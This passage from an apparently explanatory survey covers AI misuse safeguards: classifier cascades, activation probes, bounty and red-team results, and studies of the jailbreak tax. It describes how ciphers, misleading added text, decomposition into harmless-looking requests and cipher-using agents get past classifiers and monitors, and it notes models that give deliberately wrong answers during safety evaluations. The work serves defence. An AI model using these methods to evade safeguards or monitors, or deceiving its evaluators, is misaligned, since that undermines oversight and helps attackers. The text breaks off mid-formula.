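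The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in December 2025, when Anthropic ran the production system on real traffic. Reading the request and answer together explains little of this drop, because Anthropic's reconstruction of the older design, with separate classifiers, refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must come from something else, such as better training, different thresholds or a different sample of traffic. The production system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

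### Filtering by topic

OpenAI built a different kind of cascade. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its first stage is a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology. The second stage is a slower monitor that reasons about whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI used this cascade with GPT-5, after deciding to treat the model's reasoning version as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry.

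The topic is a sensible feature for a first-stage filter to check. A request for help with a biological weapon can have any wording and any stated purpose, but it's hard to get a useful answer that has nothing to do with biology. Refusing on topic alone would be a terrible policy, since it would also block biology students' homework, but the second stage can deal with the harmless requests. An attacker can still try to hide the topic with substitute words, so the filter's effectiveness depends on how well it recognises disguised biology.

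Anthropic originally aimed its first stage at jailbreak attempts instead of topics, but with its more capable models it has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of two versions of one model, says that Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. The company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. In June 2026, it said that its cybersecurity probe passed on "suspicious" traffic. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said that the probe passed on "cyber related" traffic.

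Such broad classifiers raise many false alarms, so Anthropic made each one less disruptive. When they flag a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in the early data. The new safeguards clearly intervene far more often than those behind the 0.05% refusal rate above, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects.

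Because the safeguard falls back to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, an attacker who sets it off still gets whatever help that model will give. The classifiers only have to block the extra help that Fable would have added.

For some tasks, the useful evidence is in what the user supplies. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which are what companies usually distribute. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often don't. An output classifier would have trouble applying this rule, because the description of a flaw might be much the same in both cases. The rule is also only a rough guide to intent, because anyone can download open-source code.

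Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had added training to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, extra protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Its safety overview reports that Astra handles severe cases more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including those where the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. A classifier that reads only the latest message would probably miss the cases where the danger comes from context. Astra's system card also describes monitoring of all traffic in which the model uses tools, but OpenAI introduced this to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, so it is not mainly a safeguard against misuse.

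### How the deployed systems held up

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic opened a public bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards, using Opus 4.8 with nearly identical ones. According to Anthropic, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones that also have legitimate uses. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 produced none in 2,000 submissions. But participants could not automate their attacks through a programming interface or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

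Specialists with fewer restrictions got further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, it could sometimes get an agent to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete attack. The institute had not finished testing when Fable was released. The testing firm 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get the guarded Opus 4.8 to produce ransomware, and failed. It reported that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared, as well as risky keywords.

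Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could go back and try again after each block, for up to 400 turns. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive to find that it can respond before anyone uses them widely. It is trying to make the payload detectable in the graded sense described earlier, by making it harder to hide.

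The testing firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, asking 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on only two questions, both from the second group. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce exploits for known flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

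Trajectory Labs reported 11 partial successes. One was a repair of the flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers split the work into requests that were each permitted, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small general-purpose tool. They left out the overall goal because the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable added little. But an exchange classifier could not have recognised these attacks from the requests to Fable and its answers, because neither the target nor the goal appeared in them.

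## Can the feature be read from the model's internal state?

A classifier that reads text has to see through an attacker's disguise on its own. The model under attack has to see through it too, or it could not give a useful answer. Defenders can therefore look for the harm in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to choosing the next one. The argument for doing so has three steps:

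1. To answer a disguised request well, the model must work out what the request asks for.
2. The model's activations represent what it has worked out.
3. A detector that reads the activations can therefore recognise a harmful request despite the disguise.

If this is right, harmful requests have a necessary feature at a point of observation that only the provider can see.

### What the model has to work out

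A model can't explain how to make a particular toxin without identifying the toxin, but it doesn't have to identify the user's purpose if the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, the same code could suit a backup program or ransomware. If the attacker never gave the model the purpose, reading its activations can't reveal it.

The model may also work out a request at a later layer (stage of processing) than the one the detector reads. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, gave three small open models sensitive requests in a simple cipher. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle instead of refusing. In one of them, Phi-4-mini, the encoded requests scored no higher than harmless ones at the layer that normally triggers a refusal, and scored higher only in later layers. Frank leaves open whether the later rise means the model understood the request or was just processing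 a cipher, and advises defenders not to rely on a single early layer.

### Whether the activations show it

The model computes its answer from its activations, so anything that affects the answer must pass through them. But a detector also needs the activations to encode that the request is harmful, in a form it can find.

There is some evidence that harmfulness can be read from a model's internal state. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one pattern of activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. A jailbreak might therefore prevent the refusal but leave the harmfulness pattern intact.

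Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for a safety signal that survives jailbreaking in two Llama models. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only jailbreaks that worked on requests the model otherwise refused, which left 378 for one model and 176 for the other. These jailbreaks suppressed some components that contribute to refusal, but a substantial safety signal remained in the middle layers. A detector that only read such signals was competitive with other methods.

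However, attackers can also make activations look harmless, and *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the internal signs of harmfulness as well as those of refusal. The model must still represent the content of the request to answer it, but the pattern a detector has learned to read may be gone. The second step of the argument therefore holds for the information the model needs, but not for any fixed sign of harm. Such a sign is necessary only in the graded sense, to the degree that it is hard to suppress without spoiling the answer.

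### A linear probe

The simplest detector for activations is a linear probe. Suppose that a model represents a token at some layer by d numbers, x₁ to x_d. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

It then turns the score z into a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 3 about 95% and a score of −3 about 5%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b to fit labelled examples but leaves the model itself unchanged.

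The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and z measures how far a token's activations lie along it. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so it can't learn that two numbers indicate harm only in a particular combination. A small neural network reading the same activations might learn this. The argument above doesn't require the representation to be linear, but the detectors that need the least compute do.

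In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of probe in an early defence based on this argument. They claimed that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that produces it, so defenders need not anticipate every attack. Their main method, circuit breakers, changes the representation instead of reading it. During training, it pushes the activations for harmful answers to right angles with their original direction, while keeping those for harmless text close to what they were. This is meant to disrupt a harmful answer as the model begins to write it.

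Across five tests, the original Llama 3 8B complied with an average of 32.6% of harmful requests. A linear probe reduced this to 9.0%, a small neural network probe to 6.8% and circuit breakers to 3.1%. The probes were tested only against attackers who did not know about them. Circuit breakers also worked less well on kinds of harm unlike those in their training data, so defenders still had to anticipate the kind of harm, even if they did not have to anticipate the method of attack.

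### Training a probe on unfinished answers

Anthropic's production safeguards use a linear probe that reads every layer of the model at once. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training method so that the probe could evaluate an answer while the model was still generating it.

They averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray token could not make a whole answer look harmful:

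z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

They also changed how training penalises errors, so that the probe could give a low score to the harmless opening of an answer that later turns harmful. Let Lₜ be the usual penalty after token t, which is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The total penalty, or loss, is a weighted sum:

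L = Σₜ wₜLₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

This formula, called a softmax, gives the tokens with the highest scores most of the weight, and an even larger share when τ is small. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an answer are −4, −2 and 3, which gives them weights of about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, because the low early scores hardly count. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.06, and training would push those early scores up. If the exchange is harmless, the high score raises the loss to 3.03, compared with 1.06 under equal weights. The probe therefore learns to keep its score low until harm appears and to avoid even a brief false alarm, which would be enough to stop the answer. This weighting worked better than the running-maximum method Anthropic used for its 2025 output classifier.

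### Cost and accuracy

Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

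To test accuracy, they trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from people's earlier attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared it with two classifiers that read text, and set every detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. When the probe read all the model's layers, it let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did worse with fewer layers, which fits Frank's warning about relying on one early layer. The probe beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness that matching refusal rates on everyday chats would not reveal.

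Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave the best results, better than either detector alone or the two text classifiers together. Combining detectors helps little when they miss the same attacks, and the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All the detectors were trained on similar data, so the activations apparently provide evidence that the text classifiers don't extract. That evidence might be the model's own decoding of the disguise, which would fit the argument, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

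When the Haiku classifier ran only on exchanges the probe flagged, the two together still outperformed the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. The attacks in these comparisons were fixed in advance, unlike those in the later bounty programme.

### Harm or familiar phrasing?

A probe can score well without recognising harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used for training, but they recognised at most 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, and in some cases under 1%.

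Wang and colleagues then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes passed most of them, and in some cases all. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases had also done nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

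These probes had evidently learned how people phrase the harmful requests in those collections. Like the statistical PDF detectors, they used whatever separated their training examples, and phrasing was enough to do that. The activations may still contain a better signal of harm. A developer can make phrasing less useful to a probe by training it on harmful requests in many disguises and harmless requests that look alarming.

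*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) reports better results against a harder disguise. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own data, which an attacker can use to teach it a code. Probes detected over 99% of encoded harmful requests, including kinds of code absent from the probes' training data. The study excluded two stronger codes because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them, which fits the claim that a useful answer requires understanding. But it measured false alarms only on models customised for harmless purposes, not on harmless requests in code, so a probe that reacted partly to the code itself would also have scored well.

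They also found at least 100 directions, all at right angles to one another, that each contained enough information for a probe to detect harmfulness with perfect accuracy. A probe that relies on one of them could miss harm that appears along another.

A provider can also make the activations easier to read by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it could not affect the reply. They tested the probes on collections of requests left out of training and measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The instruction raised this chance by 3.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen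 model that was already close to the maximum. Calling the classes "A" and "B" helped almost as much as calling them "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness.

### What broke in Gemini's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones raised the cost 22-fold. They then tested the probes on prompts that combined a harmful request with huge amounts of ordinary code. Comparable harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

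The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector missed and the percentage of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
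| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The ordinary linear probe failed because it averaged the scores of all the tokens. If 100 tokens score 10 and 100 score −1, the average is 4.5. If 900,000 tokens score −1 instead of 100, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but even small weights add up over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

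Taking the highest running average from the same kind of linear probe detected nearly all the attacks. The signal had been in the activations, but the earlier detector had lost it by averaging. However, a long prompt gives harmless passages many chances to score high, so false alarms rose sharply. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest result. It handled long prompts almost as well as the probe trained on them, without the extra computation that such training requires.

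The chosen probe did worse with other changes, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had worked into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the same prompts, missed 14% and 21%. Using a probe first, and Flash only when the probe was uncertain, gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The work led Google to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. They also studied only what users send, not what the model writes.

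### Directions that change during a conversation

Another difficulty is that the meaning of a direction can change over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to simple questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

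Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a more robust direction for factuality. But after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, this direction also reversed for questions on that subject, though it still worked for general science questions. The same thing happened when the researchers inserted a conversation written by a different model. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

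Lampinen and colleagues did not test a direction for harmful requests, so such a direction may be more stable than the ones they tested. But a provider can't assume a probe that works on opening messages will still work after a long role-play, even if the model understands every request. The provider has to test the probe on such conversations, because its score may mean something else in any that are left out.

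## Does disguising a request cost the attacker the model's ability?

Senders of phishing emails could distort the text in their images only so far, because the victim still had to read it. Jailbreaks may have a similar limit. A request in cipher is harder for a classifier to recognise but also harder for the model to understand, and a model that has to reply in cipher must encode its answer as well as do the task. Attackers might therefore have to choose between answers that a classifier blocks and answers too poor to use. If so, a classifier's failure to catch some disguises would matter less, because the answers it let through would be of little use to the attacker.

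Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. How much a developer can rely on this loss depends on how large it is and whether attackers can avoid it.

### Wrong answers that look right

Measuring how much ability a model loses on disguised harmful requests is hard, because someone has to tell correct answers from wrong ones. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts useless answers into those that miss the attacker's goal, those that are incoherent, and those that are relevant but factually wrong or impossible to carry out. Attackers can see when an answer is incoherent or off topic, but they and automatic graders have more trouble spotting a mistake stated confidently.

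*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic graders on 154 such answers. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. The paper's own grader, which splits an answer into steps, checks each step with a web search and then checks whether the steps would work in that order, still accepted 42.2%. Nobody had independently confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong, so some of those it accepted may have been correct.

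Wu and colleagues also rearranged ordinary how-to guides so that some steps came before others they depended on. StrongREJECT rejected only 1.5% of the guides it had previously accepted, compared with 61% for the new grader. The new grader also rejected between 22.1% and 51% of the supposed successes sampled from three of the four public collections of jailbreak results the team tested.

However, these rejections don't measure the jailbreak tax. A model may give a wrong answer because it never knew the right one, so researchers also need to know how well the same model does without a jailbreak.

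### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by using harmless questions with known answers. They measured a model's normal accuracy, made the model refuse to answer the questions, and then jailbroke it to see how many it still got right. The questions included 1,000 multiple-choice items on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty.

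The researchers used three methods to make models refuse. The simplest was a standing instruction not to discuss maths, which caused Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to refuse more than 99% of the maths questions. The second was to train models on examples of refusals. The third, used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, was to reword the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. Strange wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak, so they also wrote matching problems about unicorns and magic potions and used the model's accuracy on those as the baseline.

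Let B be the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. Let J be the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives, leaving out refusals. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (B − J) / B

For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the school maths problems. A tax of 91% would leave it solving about 8%.

Because J excludes refusals, a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax. It makes sense to separate refusals from wrong answers, because an attacker can recognise a refusal at once and try something else, but may discover a wrong answer only when an experiment fails.

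In one problem, the correct answer was that one worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than another. The team reworded the problem to make the cargo contraband and jailbroke the model, which explained its working in detail but answered 7.

### Some jailbreaks cost nothing

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that accuracy fell by up to 92%. The most damaging attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the school maths problems by 91%. Rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the problems about bombs and drugs, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

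Other methods did little or no damage to accuracy. Training the model not to refuse largely preserved it, and so did filling the prompt with examples of a model complying, although the latter often failed to get an answer at all. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from what a particular jailbreak does to the request, not from getting past the safeguards as such. The researchers also found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

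Those experiments mostly used published attacks on refusals that the researchers had added themselves. In a smaller test at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues used two jailbreaks designed to evade the company's 2025 classifiers. The jailbreaks split the request into scattered pieces and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other.

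The questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The first jailbreak cut the model's margin above that score by about 85%, and the second cut it by about half. Both losses are large, but Cunningham and colleagues were more concerned about the difference between them. Because one disguise reduced the model's ability much less than the other, attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it even less.

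### More capable models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied the question on a larger scale at Anthropic. They collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty participants, government testers and published research. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play or instructions planted in the prompt. The team tried them on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology:

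- WMDP tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons.
- ProtocolQA asks about laboratory procedures.
- VCT asks about practical virology.
- CloningScenarios consists of long problems about joining pieces of DNA.
- GPQA Diamond is the science test that Anthropic had used with Opus 4.

A crude jailbreak might make a model look less able than it is, so the researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode the text before doing anything else. They kept the best result for each jailbreak and for the model without one. No single way of asking was best more than about a fifth of the time. Choosing the best one afterwards somewhat overstates what attackers could achieve, because they have no answer key for dangerous questions.

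The table shows the average percentage of its normal accuracy that each model lost, calculated from the accuracies Zhu and colleagues report. They ran Opus 4.6 twice, the second time with reasoning effort set to maximum.

| Model | WMDP | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
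| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks steadily as the models improve. Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort comes from CloningScenarios, and the model's average loss on the other four tests is only 3.5%. CloningScenarios is a small test, apparently with 33 questions, since all the normal accuracies on it are multiples of 1/33.

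Despite the 25% loss on that test, the attacker still got more correct answers by using maximum effort. It raised the model's accuracy under a jailbreak from 62.7% to 73.2%, though the gap widened because normal accuracy rose more, from 75.8% to 97%. On every test, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better than Sonnet 4.5 without any jailbreak. A developer who considers only the percentage lost could conclude that a new model is safer under attack than an old one when it gives attackers more help.

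### Why the studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend. The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 70B and 8B versions.

The kinds of jailbreak may explain the difference. When a second model rewrites a maths problem, it can change or drop a detail on which the answer depends, and even a more capable target model cannot recover a missing number. The researchers knew of this risk, and in some versions of the attack they told the rewriting model not to change the question itself. The jailbreaks in the Claude study use fixed templates, and a cipher normally preserves every word of the request, so a model that decodes it perfectly loses no information. If this explanation is right, better models avoid the tax when the disguise is reversible but not when it damages the question. Neither study tested this directly.

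There is good evidence that how well a model decodes a disguised question affects how well it answers. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts of three models answering GPQA Diamond and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding a question successfully and answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and other jailbreaks without ciphers, which leave much less to decode, lowered performance by less than 10% for most models other than Haiku.

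Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause greater losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. The strangeness of the text made no difference once the researchers accounted for length. Length may partly explain the poor results on CloningScenarios, whose long questions become much longer in cipher. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each of these questions, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond.

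The evidence from other companies' models is indirect. *CipherBank* tested how well older models could decrypt text and found that models trained to reason, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did much better than general chat models, such as GPT-4o, but still had difficulty. This fits the idea that disguising a request reduces a model's ability less as models get better at decoding, but *CipherBank* did not measure how a disguise affects the answer. Timm and colleagues tested newer models from four companies and allowed only one encoding per attack because stacked encodings tended to make prompts unreadable to the model, so attackers can still disguise a request too heavily. They did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. Zhu and colleagues expect but have not shown that their trend holds outside the Claude family.

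### Recalling and reasoning

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that mostly require knowledge. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test requires by comparing a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 12% of normal accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

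For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the tests by how much reasoning they required gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss. Haiku 4.5 showed little sign of this pattern, presumably because it often failed to decode the question and so never began reasoning about it. The pattern could have other causes, since there were only five tests and they also differed in subject and length.

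One possible explanation is that a model has to track the disguise and the problem at the same time, and a small slip early in its reasoning spoils everything after it. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Guo, Sleight and Roger, whose earlier work they cite, found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in cipher, even one they can translate accurately, so reading a disguised question and reasoning in disguise are separate skills.

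Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbroken models did not lose more of their accuracy on harder maths problems than on easy ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Claude results, because even the easy school problems took several steps to solve, so the study compared easier with harder reasoning rather than reasoning with recall.

Both studies probably underestimate how much a disguise reduces the model's ability, because their questions call for short answers. In about half of the prompting methods that Zhu and colleagues tried, the model reasoned about the disguised question and then received the answer options in plain text. An attacker who wants to get a long set of instructions past an output classifier can't rely on plain text in this way, because the model would have to write the whole answer in disguise.

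### Agents that have to stay in disguise

A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests how much harder that is. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. The agent could search the web and hand parts of the work to other agents. At first, it decoded its instructions and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor would have noticed. The researchers then told it to keep using the cipher and to give the other agents the same instruction.

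Across nine jailbreaks, the agent's score fell by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. By comparison, the full set of 28 jailbreaks lowered the ordinary Opus 4.6's score on single questions by about 11%.

The agent kept to the cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so a monitor could have read much of its work. If an attacker found a way to keep the agent in cipher, the loss of ability might exceed 40%, because the agent would do more of its work in disguise. But adapting the jailbreaks more skilfully might reduce the loss. Nikolić and colleagues point to AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks that found little loss, though it tested only one jailbreak.

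The web searches had to stay in plain text because a search engine can't decode a private cipher. An agent that hides its reasoning in a cipher must still use plain text with any tool that doesn't share it. The search log is therefore a better place to look than the agent's messages, at least for tasks that require a search.

### Evading the detector without hiding the question

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to make the harmful content hard to read. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack that leaves the question unchanged and adds text that misleads the classifier. They ran it on 25 harmful biology requests against the classifiers Anthropic had deployed on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The classifiers failed to block 92% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model.

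The attack lowered these models' accuracy on the harmless tests by less than 5%, and by only 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The added text had nothing to do with the question and didn't need decoding, so the researchers think the models could ignore it.

With only 25 requests, each one changes a rate by four percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates also count every exchange the classifier did not block, which could include some where the model refused. Even so, evading the classifier does not have to reduce the model's ability. Across 135 versions of the added text, some misled the classifier much more than others, but the more misleading versions did not make Sonnet 4.5 any less accurate.

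The other jailbreaks don't show a consistent trade-off between evasion and accuracy either. One complex cipher evaded the classifiers on between 52% and 92% of the requests and reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Another attack, which planted misleading instructions, evaded them on 84% of the requests for two of the models and reduced accuracy by only 10–14%. Most of the remaining jailbreaks hardly ever evaded the classifiers, however much they reduced accuracy.

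An attacker can face a trade-off between evasion and accuracy only if beating the detector requires hiding the content. The automated attack left the content readable and exploited the classifier's errors in judging it. The malicious PDFs similarly kept everything they needed, but a detector failed to recognise it. The remedy in such cases is a better detector, or a second one that doesn't make the same mistakes.

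### What the attacker has to preserve

A disguise doesn't necessarily damage the payload, even though the payload has to survive it. The damage depends on how the disguise works and how well the model handles it, and both can change in the attacker's favour.

Average losses also overstate the protection, because attackers don't choose jailbreaks at random. Let E be the set of attacks that evade a safeguard, and T(a) the tax that attack a imposes. The most a developer can count on is the smallest tax in that set:

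min T(a), over all a in E

A jailbreak that the classifier reliably blocks does not count toward this figure, however much it reduces the model's ability. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study could not get past the classifiers then in use. Among those that could, the automated attack reduced ability the least, so the tax a developer could count on was below 5% for all three protected models.

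Tests that use harmless questions can also miss a different kind of loss. Panfilov and colleagues describe models that give deliberately wrong answers when they judge a request to be malicious. An ordinary biology question should not trigger this behaviour, so jailbroken models might do worse on real harmful requests than on the tests. But the behaviour varies unpredictably even between models of the same family, and an attacker who persuaded the model that the request was legitimate would presumably get an honest answer.

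A small loss of ability could still matter in a long process. In Sharma and colleagues' ten-step example, a novice with an unguarded model's help has about a 60% chance of completing every step. If a jailbreak reduces the chance of success at each step by 7.7%, the overall chance falls to 27%, while a 2% reduction lowers it to 49%. An attacker who can notice and correct mistakes would lose less, so even this modest protection is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a jailbroken model is less helpful to attackers unless they have tested that model with the particular jailbreak and task.

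## What happens when the harm is spread over many requests?

Some attackers can split a harmful task into plain, harmless-looking questions that the provider would answer for anyone, then combine the answers elsewhere. This is called a decomposition attack. It avoids the risk of getting a worse answer by disguising a question, and it doesn't rely on fooling a classifier with extra text, a weakness that the developer may fix. The testers at Trajectory Labs turned to decomposition when Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests that stated their goal.

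Real attackers also spread harm over many requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent against thirty targets. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, such as mapping a system or checking login details. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

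When an attacker spreads a harmful task over many requests, no single answer has to contain the payload, but the attacker still needs all the answers. The feature the attack must keep is therefore the full set of answers held by one party. A provider can observe that set only if it can tell which requests belong together.

### Learning a forbidden answer from permitted ones

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, succeeds when the model produces a forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any particular output is forbidden. A filter that blocks every forbidden output defeats the security adversary but may not stop the inferential one.

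Glukhov and colleagues measure an inferential adversary's success by the change in what it believes. Let p be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

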